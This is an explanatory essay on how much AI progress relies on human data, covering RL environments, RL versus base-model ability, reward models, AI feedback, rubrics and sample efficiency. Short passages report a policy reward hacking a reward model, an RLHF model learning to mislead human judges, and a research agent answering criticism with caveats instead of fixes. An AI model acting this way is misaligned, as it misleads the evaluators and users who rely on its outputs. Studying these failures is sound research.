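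There is some direct evidence that better models build better environments. Wang's team ran the same pipeline with three different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working environment code 99 percent of the time, GPT-5 87 percent and the smaller open model Qwen3.5 77 percent. Judges found bugs in most of the environments from every model: 89 percent of Claude's, 83 percent of GPT-5's and all of Qwen3.5's. All three models are now fairly old, so a developer starting today would probably get better results.

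Better methods help too. *EnvAgent* (2026), from November, tests whether software can install and run 54 public repositories and research projects. Its own procedure succeeded on an average of 43.5, against 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code in matched comparisons. The paper still calls building environments a bottleneck.

Working code is only one part of an environment's quality. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers have good ways to check whether environments are correct but have done much less to measure how varied, complex or realistic they are. Without better measures of these qualities, it is hard to say how much environments have improved overall, let alone how much of the improvement is due to AI labour.

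Greenblatt's claim is therefore most convincing for coding and simple tool use, where a few researchers with cheap models have built thousands of useful environments. It is much less certain for professional work like the projects that experts acted out for *APEX-Agents*. None of these studies compared training the same model on expert-made environments like those and on machine-built substitutes. Most also trained models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, which can still learn from tasks that would be far too easy for a frontier model.

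## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out those learned from human text

Even systems that build their own tasks start from a model pretrained on human text, and some researchers think this starting point limits what RL can achieve. If so, human data matters much more than you would guess from the small number of human-written tasks.

### The base-model argument

The argument that whatever RL achieves depends on human text starts from the premise that RL strengthens only behaviour the model already produces sometimes. The model's behaviour at the start of RL comes from pretraining, and pretraining text is largely human.

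Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular proof in each rollout. It needs a million rollouts on average to earn its first reward, and there is a 37 percent chance that a million rollouts all fail. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is an average of 10 billion tokens for one success on one problem. With GRPO and groups of 16, the model would go through 62,500 groups on average, and it would learn nothing from nearly all of them. No developer would run the task for that long.

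Patel went further on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that companies need huge numbers of expert examples in every field because the model needs some chance of anticipating the correct solution. But a model can also get that initial chance from web text, another model's examples or practice on easier tasks.

The premise also holds only for a single update, not for a whole training run. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 25 percent of the time. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. If RL on easier problems raises its success at each step to 90 percent, the chance of a full solution rises to 35 percent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new lines of reasoning this way, by improving the model at smaller tasks it can already solve.

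AlphaGo Zero shows that RL can sometimes work without human examples. Even random play produces a winner in every game of Go, so there was always a result to learn from. Random text, however, almost never contains a correct proof, so a language model needs a better starting point. The base-model argument is therefore convincing about where these abilities come from, and fairly convincing that some human text is necessary in practice, but it shows little about how much a developer would gain by buying more of it.

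### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of RL without human examples comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to RL. The model made 16 attempts at each question. It earned rewards for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but not for how it reasoned.

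During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. The model also began to reason at much greater length, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

DeepSeek had removed the demonstrations but kept a lot of other human material. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which Guo and colleagues' supplement describes as web pages and e-books. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text, though some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. The RL data included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and contests, along with coding, science and logic problems. Some of the logic problems were synthetic, but people had presumably written most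 of the other problems and their answers.

Guo and colleagues accept much of the base-model argument. They say pretraining exposed the model to a lot of mathematical and programming reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. In their view, getting more out of such a model requires hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute, rather than large-scale human annotation.

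The length of the run supports this account. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in total but only about 26 per question. A solution with a one-in-a-million chance would almost never have appeared, so the model must have learned mainly from solutions it already had a reasonable chance of producing at that point in training.

The choice of base model mattered too. The 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models DeepSeek tried first didn't improve meaningfully on AIME, but larger ones did. However, RL worked on another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. So size doesn't fully explain the difference, and Qwen2-Math's specialised training in mathematics probably helped. Qwen2-Math-7B also came out before OpenAI's o1, so it can't have learned its reasoning from the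 output of o1 or later reasoning models.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning that human annotators had helped to rewrite. It also added several hundred thousand other examples, mostly from models, and rewards based on preferences. The AIME mathematics score barely changed, at 79.8 percent, but the additions made the model much more useful to people. Its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 46.6 to 83.3.

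### What the base model can already solve

To find out whether RL adds abilities, researchers compare models before and after it using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers don't know p, so they usually make n attempts, count the number c that succeed, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success:

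estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is averaged over all the problems in a test.

A model can get better at pass@1 and worse at pass@256, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
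| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The RL-trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on several mathematics benchmarks. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Tests of coding and of mathematics with images gave similar results, although most of those comparisons started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

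In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. The team also found that the base model assigned a high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, which suggests that the base model could easily have generated them.

With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than its base model at every k plotted. This fits Patel's view that new abilities come from new data. But the data came from R1, which had developed much of its reasoning through RL on a far larger base model, so the result isn't evidence that new abilities have to come from human experts.

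One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that RL then helps at every value of k.

Luck probably doesn't explain all of the earlier result, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts at the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems in a school mathematics set and for 5 of 6 on AIME. The base models also caught up on coding problems, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

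### Building new skills from old ones

Another objection is that these RL runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that the base model can't solve even in very many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports this. It found that short RL mostly taught a model to format its answers properly, but another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even when format didn't count. However, it also examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model had got right only after RL, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

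Ordinary mathematics is a poor test of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, because the base model has already seen so much of it. Several teams have therefore invented tasks for which they know exactly what the model has learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of functions that change strings of letters. For example, if one function reverses a string and another doubles each letter, applying them in turn to "cat" gives "tac" and then "ttaacc".

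RL taught the model to combine functions in ways it hadn't seen before, including combinations of more functions than it had practised with. Next-token training on the same data did not teach this. RL worked only when its tasks required combining functions. When the model practised only single functions, it got better at those but still couldn't combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reached the same conclusion using problems about ways of storing data in a computer.

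*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had practised with, and problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. It still struggled with some structures that required a long chain of nested calculations.

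*Select and Improve* (2026) partly disagrees. In its experiments, a model that had first imitated solutions to some two-part problems learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts. A model without those examples didn't improve, even though it knew how to do each part. One possible reason is that RL used only the longer problems, which may have been too hard for the second model ever to earn a reward. A few examples or some easier tasks might be enough for it to start improving.

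In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also found that the effect of RL depended on problem difficulty. They pretrained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used RL on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as in real mathematics. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were much harder than those in pretraining.

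The team also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, such as problems about schools instead of zoos. RL failed in the new setting if simple examples of it made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data or less. With 1 percent, the model could learn through RL to solve problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. This supports the claim that RL has to build on something learned in pretraining. It counts against Patel's claim that the model needs vast numbers of expert examples, since a small share of easy ones was enough. The exact percentage probably doesn't carry over to frontier models, whose training data is much larger and more varied.

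*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) tracks the formation of new skills in a model that simplifies strings of letters using fixed rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Pretraining contained only single steps like these. During RL, the model began to combine them, going directly from "bae" to "a", and later used these shortcuts more often than single steps.

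The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the model after RL could reliably solve problems of that kind within 16 attempts. This was partly because each attempt was limited to 256 tokens, too few for the step-by-step solutions. The base model might have solved some with a higher limit. RL taught the model a shorter method rather than new rules, but that still made a large practical difference. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar result on problems about simplifying logic circuits.

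### The evidence in late 2026

Papers from October 2026 still mostly find that RL draws out abilities the base model already has. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to its RL-trained counterpart's. This effect depends on associations in the training data, and changing those associations can remove it.

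*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates three kinds of improvement: finishing within the token limit, answering more reliably, and solving new problems. It counts a problem as new only if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets them all wrong, and concludes that such gains are rare. Their rarity is more striking because the test is generous. A base model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem would fail all eight attempts about two thirds of the time, and the problem could then count as new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the gain on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

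The results are reasonably consistent. In subjects that pretraining covers thoroughly, RL mainly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. It can add new abilities when the tasks are slightly too hard for the model and the model already has the component skills. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes a similar consensus but calls the debate unresolved. It is uncertain how much of the progress at companies like Anthropic comes from new abilities and how much from greater reliability, because the clearest evidence of new abilities comes from experiments with small models and artificial tasks.

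Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A program that typed random letters would eventually write any proof, but nobody would say it already knew how. Whether a base model "has" an ability that shows up once in 1,000 attempts depends partly on how "has" is defined. For a company, it is more useful to know whether the base model's success rate is high enough for RL to start working.

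If a model's success rate on a task is too low for reinforcement learning to work, the company has to find a way to raise it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RL has nothing to learn from on the problems that most need new reasoning, and argues that a suitable sequence of training can overcome this. Expert examples can also help, and may be the best option in fields with little public text. But when the model already has the component skills, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks may be enough, and models can write many of those tasks themselves.

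### RL as data generation

Patel describes RL as a kind of synthetic data generation. The company uses a lot of compute to search for attempts that pass a grader, then trains the model to predict those attempts, much as the model learned to predict web text. For the date library bug, the model might attempt a fix 16 times, succeed four times and learn from those four attempts.

The simplest kind of RL trains a model only to imitate its own successes. A success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and nothing is subtracted from these scores, so failures have no effect on the update.

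GRPO also learns from the failures. Suppose the model makes the same pointless edit in one of the four successful attempts and in nine of the 12 failed ones. A model trained to imitate only the successes copies the edit along with the rest of that attempt. Under GRPO, the edit gets an advantage of +1.73 once and −0.58 nine times, for a total of about −3.5, so training discourages it.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with imitating successful attempts. Imitation worked better at first but soon levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and did much better on the hardest problems. The model trained by imitation produced many new shortcuts, but most broke the rules. Patel's description is therefore a good first approximation, but it leaves out an important part of how RL works.

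Patel's description of RL as data generation also supports his wider argument less than it seems to. If the description is right, better data does explain much of the recent progress in AI. But the model writes this data itself, and the grader adds the information about which attempts are right. When the grader is a computer program, people may have contributed only the task and the test. Greenblatt could accept Patel's description and still argue that paid experts play a small part.

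### How much a model can learn from a score

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ord estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits once the model can predict text fairly well.

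In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model learns at most 1 bit from each attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token if an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and a hundred times less if it takes a million. Ord estimates that RL's overall disadvantage is between 1,000-fold and 1,000,000-fold.

Even 1 bit is possible only when the model succeeds half the time. If p is the chance of success, the average information in a result is:

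bits per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives an average of 0.14 bits of information when the model succeeds 2 percent of the time, and about 0.00002 bits when it succeeds one time in a million, because the model nearly always fails and the result is easy to predict.

By this measure, reinforcement learning gave R1-Zero very little information. Its 5.3 million attempts provided at most one bit each about which answers were correct, or less than a megabyte in total. At 3 bits per token, its pretraining text contained about eight million times as much. The scores therefore seem unlikely to have taught R1-Zero much mathematics it didn't already know, which fits the view that RL mostly draws out existing abilities.

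But a small amount of information can change a model a lot. The two-token cue that makes a base model reason contains at most 32 bits by Ord's own figure. Ord accepts that some bits are worth much more than others. Knowing whether a bug fix worked is useful, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment usually isn't.

AlphaGo Zero is an even clearer example. It became superhuman at Go, although the results of its 4.9 million games gave it fewer bits than R1-Zero's scores. It could do this because it also used the rules to search ahead at every move, which gave it far more to learn from than the results alone. DeepSeek tried a similar search with language models, but Guo and colleagues report in their supplement that it was difficult to scale up, partly because a text can continue in so many ways.

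Graders can also give more detailed scores, but a score from 0 to 10 has only 11 possible values and so carries at most 3.5 bits. Written feedback or checks on each step could provide more information, if the model can learn from the feedback and the checks are reliable.

Ord's best guess is that RL makes models very good at the particular tasks they train on but improves them less broadly than pretraining did. Whether he is right depends on how well skills transfer, and counting bits doesn't measure that. The comparison also matters less if pretraining can't supply the same information. A model can't learn from more web text whether its own fix to the date library works, so a company may reasonably use thousands of tokens to find out.

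## Human judgement where answers cannot be checked automatically

Tests can show whether a fix to the date library works, but no program can show whether an essay, a piece of legal advice, a product design or a research plan is any good. To use reinforcement learning on this kind of work, a company needs scores based on something else, usually human judgement.

### Why some work is hard to check

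Suppose a tenant asks a model whether a landlord can keep a $1,500 deposit to repaint a flat after four years. Many different answers could be good, so comparing the model's answer with a stored one would show little about its quality. That depends on where the tenant lives, whether the model noticed that the tenant hadn't said where, and whether the tenant can follow the advice. A court might settle the matter, but only months later and for that one tenant.

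For research, the wait can be much longer. In the *Grant Sanderson* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discuss the work of Évariste Galois that led to group theory. The French academy rejected his papers, and mathematicians took about a century to agree that his ideas were important. A grader built from the best expert opinion of his day would have given his papers a low score.

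Experts also disagree with each other. The AI conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

Writing is also hard to check automatically because an essay's wording is itself what has to be judged. Patel points out that two programmers can write a function differently and it will still do the same job, so a test of code can ignore the wording.

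Some work has a clear result but is still hard to train on. It's easy to check whether a business makes a profit, but a model can't start the same business 1,000 times from the same position to find out which decisions mattered. Patel says a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. Code is verifiable, and it is also grindable because a developer can copy a repository into as many containers as needed.

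### Preference ratings

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a consistent mark out of ten. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

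The developer uses these pairs to train the second model in RLHF, called the reward model. It is typically a language model altered to produce a single number, r, instead of text. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the numbers for two answers into the chance that a person would prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model scores one reply to the tenant at 1.2 and another at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first reply is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. If the rater picks the first reply, the error is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and the training program widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater picks the second, the error is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and the program pushes the scores in the opposite direction almost three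 times as hard.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73 percent, so the reward model learns which reply people prefer, but not whether either is good enough to send to a tenant.

Once trained, a reward model can score answers that no person has seen. Ouyang's team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model then scored about 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning. Scoring a million more would have cost little, but the scores become less trustworthy as the model being trained produces answers less like the ones people ranked. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its comparisons of answers. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did hardly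 better than chance. When the team trained a language model to score highly on one of the smaller models, its score from the large model rose at first and later fell, which is a form of reward hacking.

So people have to supply thousands of comparisons at the start, and probably new ones as the model changes. The comparisons are also noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

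### AI feedback from written principles

A model can make the comparisons instead. For Anthropic's Constitutional AI, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles about harmful answers. They gave a model two answers to the same prompt and a randomly chosen principle, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They then trained a reward model on the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, much as they would have used human choices.

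The 16 principles produced 182,831 comparisons, or about 11,000 each, far more than a single human rating could provide. They replaced only the human ratings of harm. People still wrote about 42,000 of the prompts and made another 135,000 comparisons to train the model to be helpful.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared one model trained to write summaries using human preferences with another trained using a model's preferences. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of an ordinary fine-tuned model 73 percent of the time, and the second model's 71 percent of the time. When the two were compared directly, people favoured neither. This is good evidence that model feedback works about as well as human feedback for summaries, which any careful reader can check against the original text. It is weaker evidence for legal advice, where a judging model may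 not know that a city changed its deposit law last month.

The principles can be very general, which makes them easy to write. "Choose the more helpful answer" applies to every question a tenant might ask, but it doesn't help the judging model decide what would be helpful in a particular case. A person has to write more specific guidance for that.

### Rubrics

A rubric for the tenant's question might look like this, with two attempts to score:

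| Criterion | Points | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that landlords usually can't charge for ordinary wear | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the rules depend on where the tenant lives | 4 | No | Yes |
| Suggests asking for an itemised list of deductions | 3 | Yes | No |
| Uses language a non-lawyer can follow | 2 | Yes | No |
| States a legal deadline without knowing the location | −6 | Yes | No |
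| Total, out of a possible 14 | | 4 | 9 |

A judging model reads each attempt and decides whether it meets each criterion. Attempt A scores 4/14, or 0.29, and attempt B scores 0.64. GRPO can use these scores just as it uses test results. A rater in a hurry might well have preferred attempt A, despite its invented deadline, because it is clear, practical and confident.

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses this scoring method. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries between them and wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations. If writing the criteria for each conversation took an hour, at the $75 to $150 an hour that Surge's subsidiary advertised for doctors, they would have cost between $375,000 and $750,000 in total. The true figure could be several times higher, since physicians also had to check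 the work, but it would still be small for a frontier company.

HealthBench is for testing, but if a training set of the same size were used with 16 attempts at each conversation and about ten criteria for each attempt, a model would have to make about 800,000 judgements in a single pass. Arora and colleagues found that their judging model, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another on whether an answer met a criterion.

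Several teams have since trained models with rubrics:

- Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Rubrics raised its HealthBench score by up to 31 percent compared with training in which the judge gave each answer one overall mark. A model wrote the rubrics, with reference answers as a guide.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people and some by models, but only about 5,000 training examples. Its average on open-ended tests, many of them about writing, rose by 5.2 points. That put it 2.4 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 20 times as large.
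- *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) deals with research plans. A model extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the model being trained did the grading. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 percent of the goals.

The research-plan experiment extracted its rubrics from existing papers, which scientists had written for other scientists, not to train models. Experts reviewed the extracted rubrics and approved 84 percent of them. They spent their 225 hours of work checking the method rather than producing training data. They also judged the plans without anyone carrying them out, so a plan that looked good to them might still fail in practice.

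A fixed rubric can't anticipate every bad habit the model picks up during training. Scale AI's talk *New Frontier of AI* describes "dynamic rubrics", in which a model compares answers produced during training and adds criteria that capture the differences. Scale reports that these worked better than fixed rubrics written by people and reduced reward hacking. A related paper, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), reports an improvement of up to 8 percent over fixed rubrics. Scale sells expert data, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much a model could add to an expert's rubric, but it also sells training environments that use this sort of method.

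These results are encouraging, but most of the tests also used judging models to score the final answers. A model trained to score well with one judging model may partly have learned what earns high scores from such models in general. The 70 percent figure for research plans is more convincing because people made the comparison.

### Does labelling need experts?

Greenblatt argues that most labelling depends on generally decent judgement, and that labellers mostly don't need to know more than the model they are training. Labelling the post about cold McDonald's, for example, required familiarity with American sarcasm but not a degree. InstructGPT also supports this view. Its 40 contractors weren't specialists in most of the subjects they labelled, yet people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the contractors' rankings to those of the original GPT-3, which was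 over 100 times larger.

For HealthBench, Arora and colleagues asked physicians to write the best answers they could, sometimes starting from answers by OpenAI's models. The physicians improved on the answers of models from September 2024, but they couldn't improve on those of models from April 2025. By that measure, editing by a single physician was no longer useful. The task may have suited the models, however, because physicians don't normally write long replies to patients' messages.

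Still, physicians wrote the criteria behind the scores in that experiment. In the tenant's rubric, anyone could add the line about plain language, but it takes some legal knowledge to see that an unqualified deadline is the most dangerous part of the reply. Once a lawyer has written a line about the deadline, a model or a person with no legal training can apply it thousands of times. Greenblatt's claim is therefore plausible if you count individual labels, since most are easy, but weaker if you weigh them by how much a company would miss them.

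General judgement can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After a model was trained on a reward meant to reflect human approval, the rate at which they accepted its wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming. The model had become more persuasive but no more accurate. Specialists, or the same people with more time, might have caught more of the errors.

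Judging models can do the easy labelling, but they have their own biases. Dubois and colleagues found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that one model's win rate on a popular test was 22.9 percent when it was told to be brief and 64.3 percent when it was told to be wordy. GPT-4 was the judge, and it evidently rewarded length. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that judging models favour text they can easily predict, and do so more than people do, whether or not the models wrote it. Training against such a judge would tend to produce long, familiar prose, much like the AI writing people complain about.

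Sanderson suggests that models can tell a B essay from an A essay but not an A essay from one you would want to read. If that is right, a judging model would help a weak writer improve and then stop helping, or make the writing worse. This is a conjecture, but it resembles the problem with fixed judges that *J-Zero* reported.

It also suggests a different kind of expert from the ones companies advertise for. A good magazine editor may know less about medicine than a frontier model and still be able to tell when an essay on medicine is dull. Greenblatt could call that judgement rather than expertise, but a company would still have to pay for it.

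### How much models have improved at hard-to-check work

Models are improving very fast on tasks with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks and has reached up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers.

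METR also tried tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

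But the models had clearly improved on the design task. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A design that meets a minimum standard can presumably still be useless to a team that already has better ideas. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of task to remain hard to establish, partly because scoring each attempt takes an expert's time.

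Kirgis and colleagues ran a longer test using the central questions of two unpublished research papers. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments, then asked the original paper's authors to review the agent's paper. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

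The reviewers judged only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The details are more informative than the scores. The agent tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and used less than half its budget.

The agent also asked AI reviewers for comments, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers raised later. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. In this case the judging models were fairly good, but the agent was worse at knowing what to do about their criticism. That should be encouraging for training with AI feedback, as long as the judge gives graded scores instead of rejecting every attempt.

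*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites this experiment when it describes a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures that were mostly about programming and mathematics, and it warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

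Greenblatt argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it is hard to name a field with hard-to-check answers in which models didn't improve a lot between GPT-4 and Mythos. He accepts that Mythos may still be much worse than a typical professional at parts of a job. For essay writing, he expects companies to manage with a little training on human reactions, with much of the remaining ability coming from skills the models learn elsewhere.

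Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, cites figures that suggest the same. On a test by the legal AI company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent. On a set of more than 1,000 philosophical and conceptual arguments from Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, models' scores would match those of human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. Todd concludes that models are a couple of years behind on this sort of work but catching up.

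Some of Todd's examples are weaker. Readers in a *New York Times* quiz preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time, but preference training optimises for exactly this kind of quick choice between two passages, and the result doesn't show that anyone would want to read a whole AI-written book. A test of "research taste" is clever, but it turns taste into something a computer can check by scoring models on how little computing power their experiments need to reach a result.

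The two sides disagree less than it seems. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On METR's checkable tasks, the horizon was up to 27 hours, about nine times as long. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows ninefold in about 11 months, so this very rough comparison puts performance on messy real work about a year behind performance on checkable tasks.

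If both kinds of work kept improving at that rate, the delay would stay at 11 months while the gap grew from 24 hours now to about 240 hours a year from now. This would fit both Kapoor and colleagues' view that the gap is widening and Todd's view that the delay is short. Their views would conflict if hard-to-check work were improving more slowly, but there are too few measurements to tell whether it is. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, but converting that into a time horizon would require results for longer tasks.

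The source of the improvement is just as hard to identify. A model that now writes better legal advice may have learned from lawyers' rubrics, a judging model, or habits learned in mathematics and code, such as checking its own work. The companies that know how much they spent on each haven't published a comparison.

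## Sample efficiency: how much more data models need than people

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill. In June 2026, Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models are far less sample-efficient than people and may not have improved much in recent years. This is part of the basis for his view that AI progress depends on data, because if a model needs a huge amount of data for every new skill, developers have to find or produce that data.

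### Counting the words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 15-hour days, that comes to about 200 million words. The ratio of a frontier model's training data to a person's depends on where the model falls in Patel's range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

| Training tokens | Ratio to 200 million words |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
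| 15.1 trillion (pretraining of K2-Horizon's flagship) | about 75,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which is right only towards the top of this range. Measuring both human and model data in tokens, at 0.8 words per token, lowers every ratio by a fifth. But 2,000 words per waking hour is a high estimate of what a person encounters, and halving it would double the ratios.

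These ratios don't account for how much each learner ends up knowing. A frontier model can discuss contract law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no 18-year-old can do. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even a low-quality model from 2024 knew about far more subjects than any one person. Suppose a model knows as much as 1,000 different specialists, each of whom needed a separate 200 million words. The ratio would then fall to between 50 and 500 for a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens. This calculation understates the gap, because specialists share most of their upbringing and the words they have in common should be counted only once. But some of the gap clearly reflects the model's breadth of knowledge rather than slow learning.

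### Evolution and the senses

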